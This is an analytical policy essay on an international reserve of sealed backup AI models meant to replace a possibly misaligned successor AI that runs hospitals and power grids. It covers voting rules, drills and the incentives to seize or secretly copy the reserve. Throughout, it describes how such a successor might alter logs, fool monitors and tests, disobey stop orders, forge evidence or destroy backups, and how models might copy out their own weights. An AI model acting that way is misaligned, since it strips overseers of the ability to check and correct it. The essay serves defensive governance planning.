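A successor AI that runs hospitals, power grids and communications also produces most of the records about them. It could alter a log, delay a warning or write a persuasive report in its own defence. METR argued in October that developers should treat the tools for observing AI systems as critical to security, because AIs had started covering up evidence. The same month, it reported that two people had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after attacking it for three weeks. A misaligned successor would have much longer to look for such weaknesses.

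The inspectors therefore need some evidence that the successor cannot alter. They could record its actions on equipment that accepts new entries but cannot erase old ones, read electricity meters by eye, and ask hospital staff what happened. They could also occasionally plant known faults and check whether the usual reports mention them. These checks would not expose a successor that behaves perfectly while it waits, but they would make it much harder for a successor to lie about its present conduct.

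### Who decides

One official can act within hours, and governments already accept this arrangement for the uranium in the fuel bank. But a single person is easy to bribe or frighten, and neither rival is likely to let one person release its best model. A technical panel is better at weighing evidence, but its members may have worked for the companies that built the successor, and a government that dislikes the result can ignore it. A vote by the key-holding countries has more authority but is more exposed to politics, and requiring unanimity would give each rival a veto.

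MIRI's draft is the clearest example of a unanimity rule. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China. The council can do nothing new unless both agree, and each can veto the technical body that does the daily work. MIRI's *Summary* calls this "unanimous consensus". If the Director-General sees an urgent security risk, certain technical limits can be changed at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

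Unanimity suits that treaty because the treaty is mainly a ban. If the two countries cannot agree to relax the limits on training, the limits remain, which the drafters consider safe. In a reserve, the same voting rule would endanger people, because a deadlock would leave a suspect successor in charge.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, has much of the same text but a different council. It would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Members would have 24 hours to reach consensus on technical changes, after which a simple majority would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough. Washington and Beijing would hardly accept that for the release of their own models, but the 24-hour limit is worth copying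 because it prevents a government from blocking a decision by prolonging the discussion.

Different bodies could authorise different uses of the reserve. The chief inspector could order a diagnosis, because a mistake would do little harm. A panel could authorise defence. Full use could require the weighted vote described earlier (eight of 11 shares, with two for each rival), so that the vote and the keys follow the same rule. Unanimity would be appropriate for changing the rules themselves, so that a bare majority could not rewrite them in a crisis.

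The power to dismiss the chief inspector also needs limits. Both drafts let the council recall the head of the technical body, and a government that feared an investigation might try to end it by having the inspector dismissed. The rules could forbid dismissal while any application is open, and name a deputy in advance in case the rivals cannot agree on a new appointment.

### Opening unless someone gives an all-clear

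The rules described so far keep the reserve shut until somebody acts to open it. They could instead open it unless the deciders regularly certify that the successor is sound. The choice of default can matter more than the voting rule. For example, under the draft on the book's website, a country that proposes a medium-sized training run may go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days. In MIRI's draft, the same run needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, so it cannot go ahead if either fails to reply.

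Requiring a signed all-clear to keep the reserve closed makes it harder for a rival to protect a failing successor by doing nothing. It would also help if the successor had cut the deciders' communications, because their silence would trigger an opening. But a rival that wanted the reserve open could refuse to sign.

Innocent mistakes are the other drawback. Suppose the all-clear is due every three months and there is a 1 per cent chance each time that it fails to arrive because of an illness, a strike or a broken cable. Over ten years,

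chance of at least one accidental opening = 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33 per cent

Automatic opening after a missed signature would be reckless if it released the national models, but tolerable if it only started a diagnosis. Fully automatic opening would also require a machine that held the complete key, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it. A missed signature should therefore oblige people to begin the diagnosis, and the later stages should still require votes.

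The time limits must also be firm. The draft on the book's website lets the agency extend its 30-day deadline as often as it likes, subject to appeal. If the signatories of an all-clear could do the same, a reluctant rival could postpone the deadline indefinitely.

An all-clear is only as reliable as the inspection behind it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late. A misaligned model may do the most damage inside the company long before release, such as by sabotaging the model that will replace it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Apollo Research sells this kind of evaluation, but the argument is sound. For a successor that keeps receiving updates, the inspectors would have to follow the training of each update as well as question the result every three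 months. If they missed a fault because the successor recognised their tests, repeating those tests would not reveal it.

### A drill with one set of rules

The rules below combine these choices. The times are illustrative, and the holders would need to practise them.

| Stage | Who can start it | Time allowed | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Either rival, the chief inspector, or a missed all-clear | Starts within 6 hours | 10 days |
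| Defence | Four of seven panel members, if they put the chance of failure above 7% | Panel reports within 72 hours of the application | 30 days, unless renewed |
| Full use | Eight of 11 shares, if the panel puts the chance above 18% | First vote 24 hours after the report, second vote 7 days later | 30 days, unless renewed |

If the successor disobeys a stop order, the chief inspector can begin defence immediately and call the vote without waiting for the panel.

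**A false alarm.** At 09:00 on a Monday, engineers notice the successor sending data to computers outside its approved network. B applies at 11:00, alleging that it is trying to escape. By 17:00 the independent model is reading copies of the records on isolated chips, and inspectors are on their way to data centres in both countries. MIRI's draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any large group of chips within 12 hours of landing at an international airport, so the first arrive on Tuesday. That afternoon they find that a contractor had connected a test system to the internet by mistake and told the successor it was a simulation. The panel reports at 11:00 on Thursday. It puts the chance of failure at 3 per cent and votes against defence. By Friday evening the inspectors have certified that the diagnostic machines are clean. No service has been transferred, and the national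 models have stayed sealed.

**A blocked vote.** An inspector finds that the successor gives better advice to A's engineers than to B's and orders a diagnosis. After 72 hours the panel estimates a 25 per cent chance of failure, and five of its seven members vote for defence. The reserve's models are protecting power grids three hours later.

The holders vote on full use at hour 96. A opposes it. B and five of the smaller countries support it, but together they hold seven shares and eight are needed. Two countries abstain, one because it sells most of its exports to A and the other because it wants to hear A's explanation. The rules give A five days to explain, the same time MIRI's draft allows a country to answer an inquiry. On day 9, A replies that its engineers ask better questions. The inspectors put identical questions to the successor under both countries' names, and the gap remains.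 At the second vote, on day 11, the country that had wanted an explanation votes in favour, bringing the total to eight shares and opening the reserve.

The obstruction has caused a week's delay. If both countries had abstained again, the successor would have stayed in service, and defence would have ended on day 33 unless the panel renewed it. A stricter agreement could lower the requirement to seven shares at the second vote, but both rivals would have to accept that rule before knowing which of them it would hurt.

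**A real failure.** At 02:00 the operators order the successor to stop controlling a regional power grid, but it carries on. They repeat the order over a separate line at 02:20, with the same result. At 02:40 the chief inspector declares that the successor has disobeyed and starts the defence stage. The reserve's chips were switched off, so the first are ready at about 06:00. The independent model begins guarding the other grids while technicians disconnect the successor's data centres by hand.

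The holders cannot trust messages that cross the successor's networks, so they confirm their votes in person or over lines it does not run. By 14:00 seven of the nine have confirmed. Both rivals and five smaller countries are in favour, which makes nine shares. The independent model and the evaluation team then spend the night examining the two national models. They find nothing wrong with one and cannot agree about the other, which stays sealed. Hospitals get their first service from the approved model at noon on the second day, 34 hours after the first order to stop. Until then they rely on paper records and whatever help the independent model can spare.

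## Whether a reserve invites seizure

In the last of those drills, hospitals wait 34 hours for their first service from a backup model. For most of that time, the strongest models that people still trust are sealed in the custodian's buildings, and neither rival officially has anything as good. One of the rivals might seize the models instead of waiting for a vote.

That possibility leads to a general argument against having any reserve. The two rivals have given up their own systems, so the reserve is the only strong AI outside the successor, and anyone who held it alone would have a decisive advantage. Since no guard is unbeatable, someone will eventually try to seize it, and the reserve will cause the kind of fight that the rivals built the successor to avoid.

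### Five possible takers

A rival is the most obvious party to attempt a seizure, but the host state, the custodian, the successor itself, or an outsider such as a criminal gang or a third country might also try. The table gives a rough judgement of how well the argument applies to each.

| Taker | Does it lack other strong AI? | Would the reserve be decisive? | Could it beat the guards? |
|---|---|---|---|
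| A rival | Yes, unless it kept a secret copy | For some months, because it has the chips | Probably, with an army or several years |
| The host | Usually | Only with the keys and the chips as well | Easily by force, less easily in secret |
| The custodian | Yes | For some months, on the reserve's own chips | It is already inside, so the split key is the main obstacle |
| An outsider | No, since it can download open models | Rarely, for lack of chips | Unlikely, but the odds are improving |
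| The successor | No, since it is stronger than the reserve | It gains by destroying the reserve | Nobody knows |

The reserve would probably not hold the only strong AI left. Developers have released many models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recall every copy. In 2025 these open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders in hacking tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found a narrower gap in 2026, though it warned that open models might not match the leaders' latest jumps. Even a few months matter if the leading models keep doubling their efficiency at AI research every three months, because a lead of 6 to 10 months would then make a sealed model roughly 4 to 10 times as efficient as an open one.

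The rivals would also keep most of what they need to build a new model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal training know-how, which is hard to guard because it exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The paper notes that stolen know-how is valuable only to someone with enough chips, data and engineers. The United States and China have all of these, and their engineers would still remember how to train the model after a theft. Either country could train a replacement within months, so a thief would gain only a head start.

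That head start could still be decisive for a thief that has chips. The custodian's chips could run about 680 copies of a large model, while a rival that switched a million H100-equivalents back from the successor model could run 8,000 copies. A host that seized the building would have only the reserve's chips and would still need enough of the key to unlock the models. A criminal gang could probably rent enough chips for only a few copies. It might do terrible harm with them but would not become a great power, and it might prefer to sell the model to a government.

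A misaligned successor would have a different motive. It would already be stronger than anything in the reserve, but people could use the backups to replace it, so it would want to destroy them or quietly spoil them. The backups might also try to escape. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a powerful enough model could copy its own weights out of a company's computers even before its training is complete. The custodian would therefore have to watch the models it was running as well as the people outside.

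### Could anyone guard it?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts about how thieves might steal a leading model. It sorts attackers into five classes, from an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to a top-priority operation by a leading state, with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. For each class, it defines a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection a developer would need.

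In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Lisa Thiergart estimated in *Security*, an undated talk, that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level, but nobody has yet built a data centre that meets them. Some of RAND's experts thought that SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

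A sealed reserve has a large security advantage over a company. RAND assumes that a commercial model must be online to serve customers. Sealed files can stay in a room with no network connection, as SL5 calls for, and very few people need to go in. The custodian might therefore reach SL5 for its files well before any company reaches it for a working product, although it would lose much of that advantage when it switched the models on.

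Isolation would not protect the reserve from soldiers, however. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal a model includes an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND also warns that a model is much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations on their own soil. No custodian could defend a building against its host's army, and legal immunity from the host would help only as long as the host respected it.

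Digital attacks are becoming much cheaper. In April 2026 an AI model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models could break into its hardest test network, which had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had spent five months on that network and that the National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168.

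The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The models attacked a company network, so the result does not show that an AI could break into an isolated vault. Even so, $168 is well below the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest attacker, so budgets and staff numbers are no longer a good guide to what an attacker can do.

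The custodian would have to assume that a capable AI could get into any connected system around the vault, including staff email, door locks and suppliers' computers. RAND already recommends that a developer at SL3 monitor its whole supply chain, down to the air conditioners. A successor that ran the factories would be part of that supply chain, so the custodian would be wise to buy its equipment, with plenty of spares, before the successor takes over.

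### When an attempt pays

Guards do not have to be perfect if trying is a bad bet. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, V the value of success, L the penalty for failure and *c* the cost of trying. An attempt pays if

pV > (1 − p)L + c

If p = 0.3, V = 100, L = 60 and c = 5, the left side is 30 and the right side is 47, so a rival should leave the reserve alone. It would need a success chance above about 41 per cent to justify an attempt. These and all later values in this section are illustrative.

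Now suppose that this rival sees a 20 per cent chance of the other taking the reserve first, at a loss to itself of 100. Waiting then has an expected cost of 20, and avoiding that cost is a further reason to try:

30 + 0.2 × 100 = 50, against 47

The attempt now pays, although the guards are no weaker and the prize is no bigger.

The calculation puts military advantage, punishment and money on one scale. It assumes that a government is willing to gamble whenever the average result is favourable, and that a successful thief escapes punishment. Most importantly, it assumes that even a failed attempt removes the danger of coming second, perhaps because the custodian would move the models after a raid. If a failed raid left the other rival free to try, only success would remove that danger. Fear of coming second would then add only 0.3 × 20 = 6, for a total of 36 against 47, and the attempt would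 not be worthwhile. To justify it, the government would have to put the chance of coming second above 57 per cent.

If the original assumption holds, fear of a seizure can give a government reason to attempt one itself. Suppose A is certain that B will try, with the same 30 per cent chance of success. A then faces a 30 per cent chance of losing the reserve, well above the 17 per cent at which an attempt becomes worthwhile, so A should try first. B can reason in the same way about A. Yet if each is confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to try. The same reserve could therefore be left alone for decades or lead both governments to try to seize it, depending on what each expects of the other.

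Better guards can prevent the scramble. When A is certain that B will try, and both have the same chance *p*, an attempt pays if

100p + 100p > 60(1 − p) + 5

which means p > 25 per cent. If the guards keep the chance of success below that, seizing the reserve is a bad bet even for a government that is sure its rival is about to try. That is a much easier standard than stopping every attack.

### Open capture and silent copying

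The figures above apply to an open seizure, in which troops enter the building or the host locks the custodian out. The thief may get the chips as well as the models, but everyone will know within hours, and the thief is unlikely to get a second chance.

Copying the weights in secret is a different bet. The penalty for failure is smaller, because governments rarely go to war over a caught spy. The cost is smaller too. RAND points out that leading states already own the tools and the networks of compromised machines, so one more operation costs them little. The prize is also smaller, since the custodian still has the original and can give the same model to the other rival. With a success chance of 10 per cent, a prize of 60, a penalty of 5 and a cost of 1, the sums are

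0.1 × 60 = 6, against 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5

Copying is worth attempting even for a state that does not fear being beaten to it by a rival, and attempts are easy to repeat. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 serious operations a year. If 100 independent attempts each had a 2 per cent chance of success, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Someone will therefore almost certainly try copying, but an attempt at open capture is much less certain.

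The theft of a model might go unnoticed, because most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND. But a thief who wants a decisive advantage has to run thousands of copies, which takes large data centres that inspectors can visit. A government could more easily hide the chips for ten copies. A secret copy would therefore be most useful for research and espionage, or as a private fallback. That is bad, but a rival that had cheated when the two sides deleted their models would have roughly the same thing.

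### When the danger is greatest

The temptation also depends on the state of the successor. The table applies the calculation for open capture to different situations. In every row except the first, the thief thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of coming second, in which case it would lose as much as the prize is worth.

| Situation | Chance of success | Prize | Penalty | For trying | Against trying |
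|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successor works | 10% | 30 | 90 | 3 | 86 |
| It has plainly failed, and the reserve opens within days | 30% | 40 | 60 | 20 | 47 |
| Its state is in doubt, and the reserve is shut | 30% | 100 | 60 | 50 | 47 |
| It has plainly failed, but the reserve stays shut | 30% | 100 | 40 | 50 | 33 |

If the successor model works, stealing an older one is nearly pointless, because the successor would outperform it and can help guard the networks and trace the thief. If the successor simply fails, that protection is lost, but both rivals will soon receive the same older models through the custodian, so a thief would get them only a few days early.

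Doubt is dangerous because it weakens the successor's protection while the reserve stays closed. In the blocked vote described earlier, the period of doubt lasted 11 days. A government could also present a seizure as an emergency measure against a failing system, and some of its allies would believe it, which might reduce the penalty further.

On these figures, a plain failure with a deadlocked vote makes seizure more tempting than doubt does, because everyone needs the models and nobody is in a position to punish a thief. Any long gap between the loss of the successor's protection and the release of the backups is dangerous, so fast voting rules are a security measure as well as a convenience. The custodian should also bring in extra guards and observers from both rivals as soon as a diagnosis begins.

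The successor could most easily attack the reserve while everyone trusts the successor, staff accept its advice and nobody questions a software update, whereas outsiders would have their best chance in the confusion after a plain failure.

### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

American officials faced a similar problem just after the Second World War. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own every dangerous atomic plant in the world. The Authority would run the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the larger reactors, and own everything they produced, but each plant would stand on some country's soil.

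The planners relied on geography to guard against seizure. They did not expect the Authority to hold off a host's army, and they wrote that a United Nations guard might be desirable but would be "little more than a token". The Authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country gained an advantage from those on its territory. If one country seized its local plants, the others would still have similar ones. The seizure would also be a clear sign of warlike intent, and other countries could respond alone or together. The planners wanted this balance to survive even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

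The plan never took effect. The United States turned it into the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb in secret, using information its spies had taken from Los Alamos, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The planners had understood the motive for such secret projects. They wrote that while all the plants were in the United States, other countries could rely only on American goodwill or on secret projects of their own.

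A geographical balance works quite well for the chips in an AI reserve, because a data centre is large and hard to move, and its seizure would be obvious. The balance works less well for the models. A country that seized an atomic plant would still have to make bombs, whereas a country with the weights, the keys and enough chips could be running the reserve's models within hours. The weights could also be copied silently, which would give other countries no warning.

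Another part of the 1946 plan may help address copying. Only the Authority could mine uranium, so any national mine would break the rules, whatever its purpose. The planners thought it far easier to detect a banned activity than the abuse of a lawful one. The rivals could similarly ban anyone but the custodian from running the sealed models until the holders release them. An inspector who found a sealed model on a national data centre's chips would not have to prove who stole it or what they planned to do with it.

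### Remedies and their costs

Dispersal is the remedy closest to the 1946 plan. If the custodian spread its chips evenly over five countries, someone who seized one site would get enough for 136 copies of the model instead of 680. But five sites need more guards and staff, and RAND lists extra copies of sensitive files as a weakness. If each site had a 2 per cent chance of leaking readable weights over ten years, five sites would have nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one leak. Encrypting the files reduces that risk, so the custodian should disperse chips and encrypted copies, and keep readable weights in as few places as possible.

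A rule of **matched copies** would require the custodian, if one rival seized a model, to give the other rival the same model at once. The thief would have an advantage for a few days at most. If that cut the prize from 100 to 20, the case for trying would fall from 50 to 10, while the case against would stay at 47. No other remedy does as much to deter open capture. But a rival that wanted the reserve open could stage a theft by a third party and demand its copy. Matching would also leave both sides with powerful models and a new grievance.

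It would also depend on how quickly warnings arrive. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system that the United States set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to its leaders. In its first year, the system cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A custodian would need an equally fast system that did not use the successor's networks.

A reserve with weaker contents would be less worth seizing. The 1946 planners hoped to make atomic material safer by *denaturing* it, or mixing in something that made it hard to use in a bomb. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* held that this would cause "no essential loss" of usefulness for peaceful work. The claim raised enough questions that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, convened the project's leading scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing gave, according to a 1946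 Department of State press notice also titled *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. AI has no good equivalent, because the skills needed to protect a network can also be used to attack it, and a thief can retrain a model to remove its safeguards.

Separating the weights from the chips gives little protection against a rival with plenty of chips. The rivals could address this by using only chips that cannot run anything except the successor, as in the AI Futures Project's second scenario. There would then be almost nowhere to run a stolen model. But the reserve's own chips would become some of the only general-purpose AI chips in the world, which would make them a far more valuable target. The rivals would also be unable to run the backups on their own machines after a real failure.

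A device that destroyed the models when someone broke in would help some attackers. A misaligned successor, or a rival that would benefit from the loss, could destroy the backups just by setting off the alarm. Encrypted copies at other sites would again limit the harm, but triggering the device would still interrupt service if the reserve was already running hospitals.

**Agreed penalties** would make a failed seizure worse for whoever attempted it. In the example where fear makes seizure the better choice, raising the penalty from 60 to 65 would be enough to reverse that. If the chance of success were 50 per cent instead of 30, the penalty would have to exceed 130. Penalties are thus least useful where the guards are weakest, because a thief there is less likely to fail and be penalised.

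A reserve could also discourage theft by rewarding countries that follow its rules. In Forethought's plan, countries outside the project that agree not to train leading models receive cheap access to its AI, a share of the equity and the right to trade in AI products, but lose these benefits if they break the rules. With a similar arrangement, even a government that succeeded in copying the reserve's weights would risk losing its benefits if inspectors later found the copy.

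Any punishment requires identifying the thief, which is difficult. The custodian may not discover a theft for years, and the evidence may point to the wrong country. A misaligned successor could forge that evidence to set the rivals against each other. A treaty that required automatic retaliation would make such a forgery very dangerous, so the penalties should wait for an investigation that does not depend on the successor's records.

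### Strong enough to use, too weak to steal

These remedies reduce the conflict between usefulness and security but cannot remove it. A reserve strong enough to replace the successor is also worth stealing, and one that nobody would bother to steal may be too weak to be useful. Better guards widen the range of capacity at which a reserve can be both useful and secure.

Put the reserve's strength on a scale where the rivals' last national models score 100, and let that score be both the prize for seizing it and the loss from coming second. With the same penalty of 60, cost of 5 and 20 per cent fear, seizure does not pay if the strength is below

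(60 × (1 − p) + 5) ÷ (p + 0.2)

Suppose also that running essential services takes a strength of 30 and defending networks against a hostile successor takes 80.

| Thief's chance of success | Strongest reserve not worth seizing | What that reserve could do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Above 100 | Run services and defend networks |
| 30% | 94 | Run services and defend networks |
| 50% | 50 | Run services only |
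| 70% | 26 | Neither |

If the reserve is well guarded, the custodian can hold the strongest models without making open capture worthwhile. Otherwise, it must choose between a reserve that can only keep hospitals running and one that invites an attack.

Silent copying is harder to deter. If a thief gains 60 from a secret copy of a national model and loses 5 from a failed attempt, trying is worthwhile unless the chance of success is below about 9 per cent. Sealed files in an isolated room might be that secure, although nobody has measured it. A running system probably would not be, which is another reason to keep the strong models switched off. When the custodian has to run them, it should give both rivals access at the same time, so that a thief gains as little as possible.

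These calculations would not restrain a misaligned successor. It would have no trade to lose and would be trying to eliminate the reserve, so lowering the resale value of a stolen model would not deter it. Only the risk of being exposed by a failed attack might deter it, and it could avoid that risk by waiting until success was certain. The custodian's best protection is to keep some encrypted copies and key shares in places that the successor does not supply, is not connected to and has no information about, along with enough old chips to start a model there.
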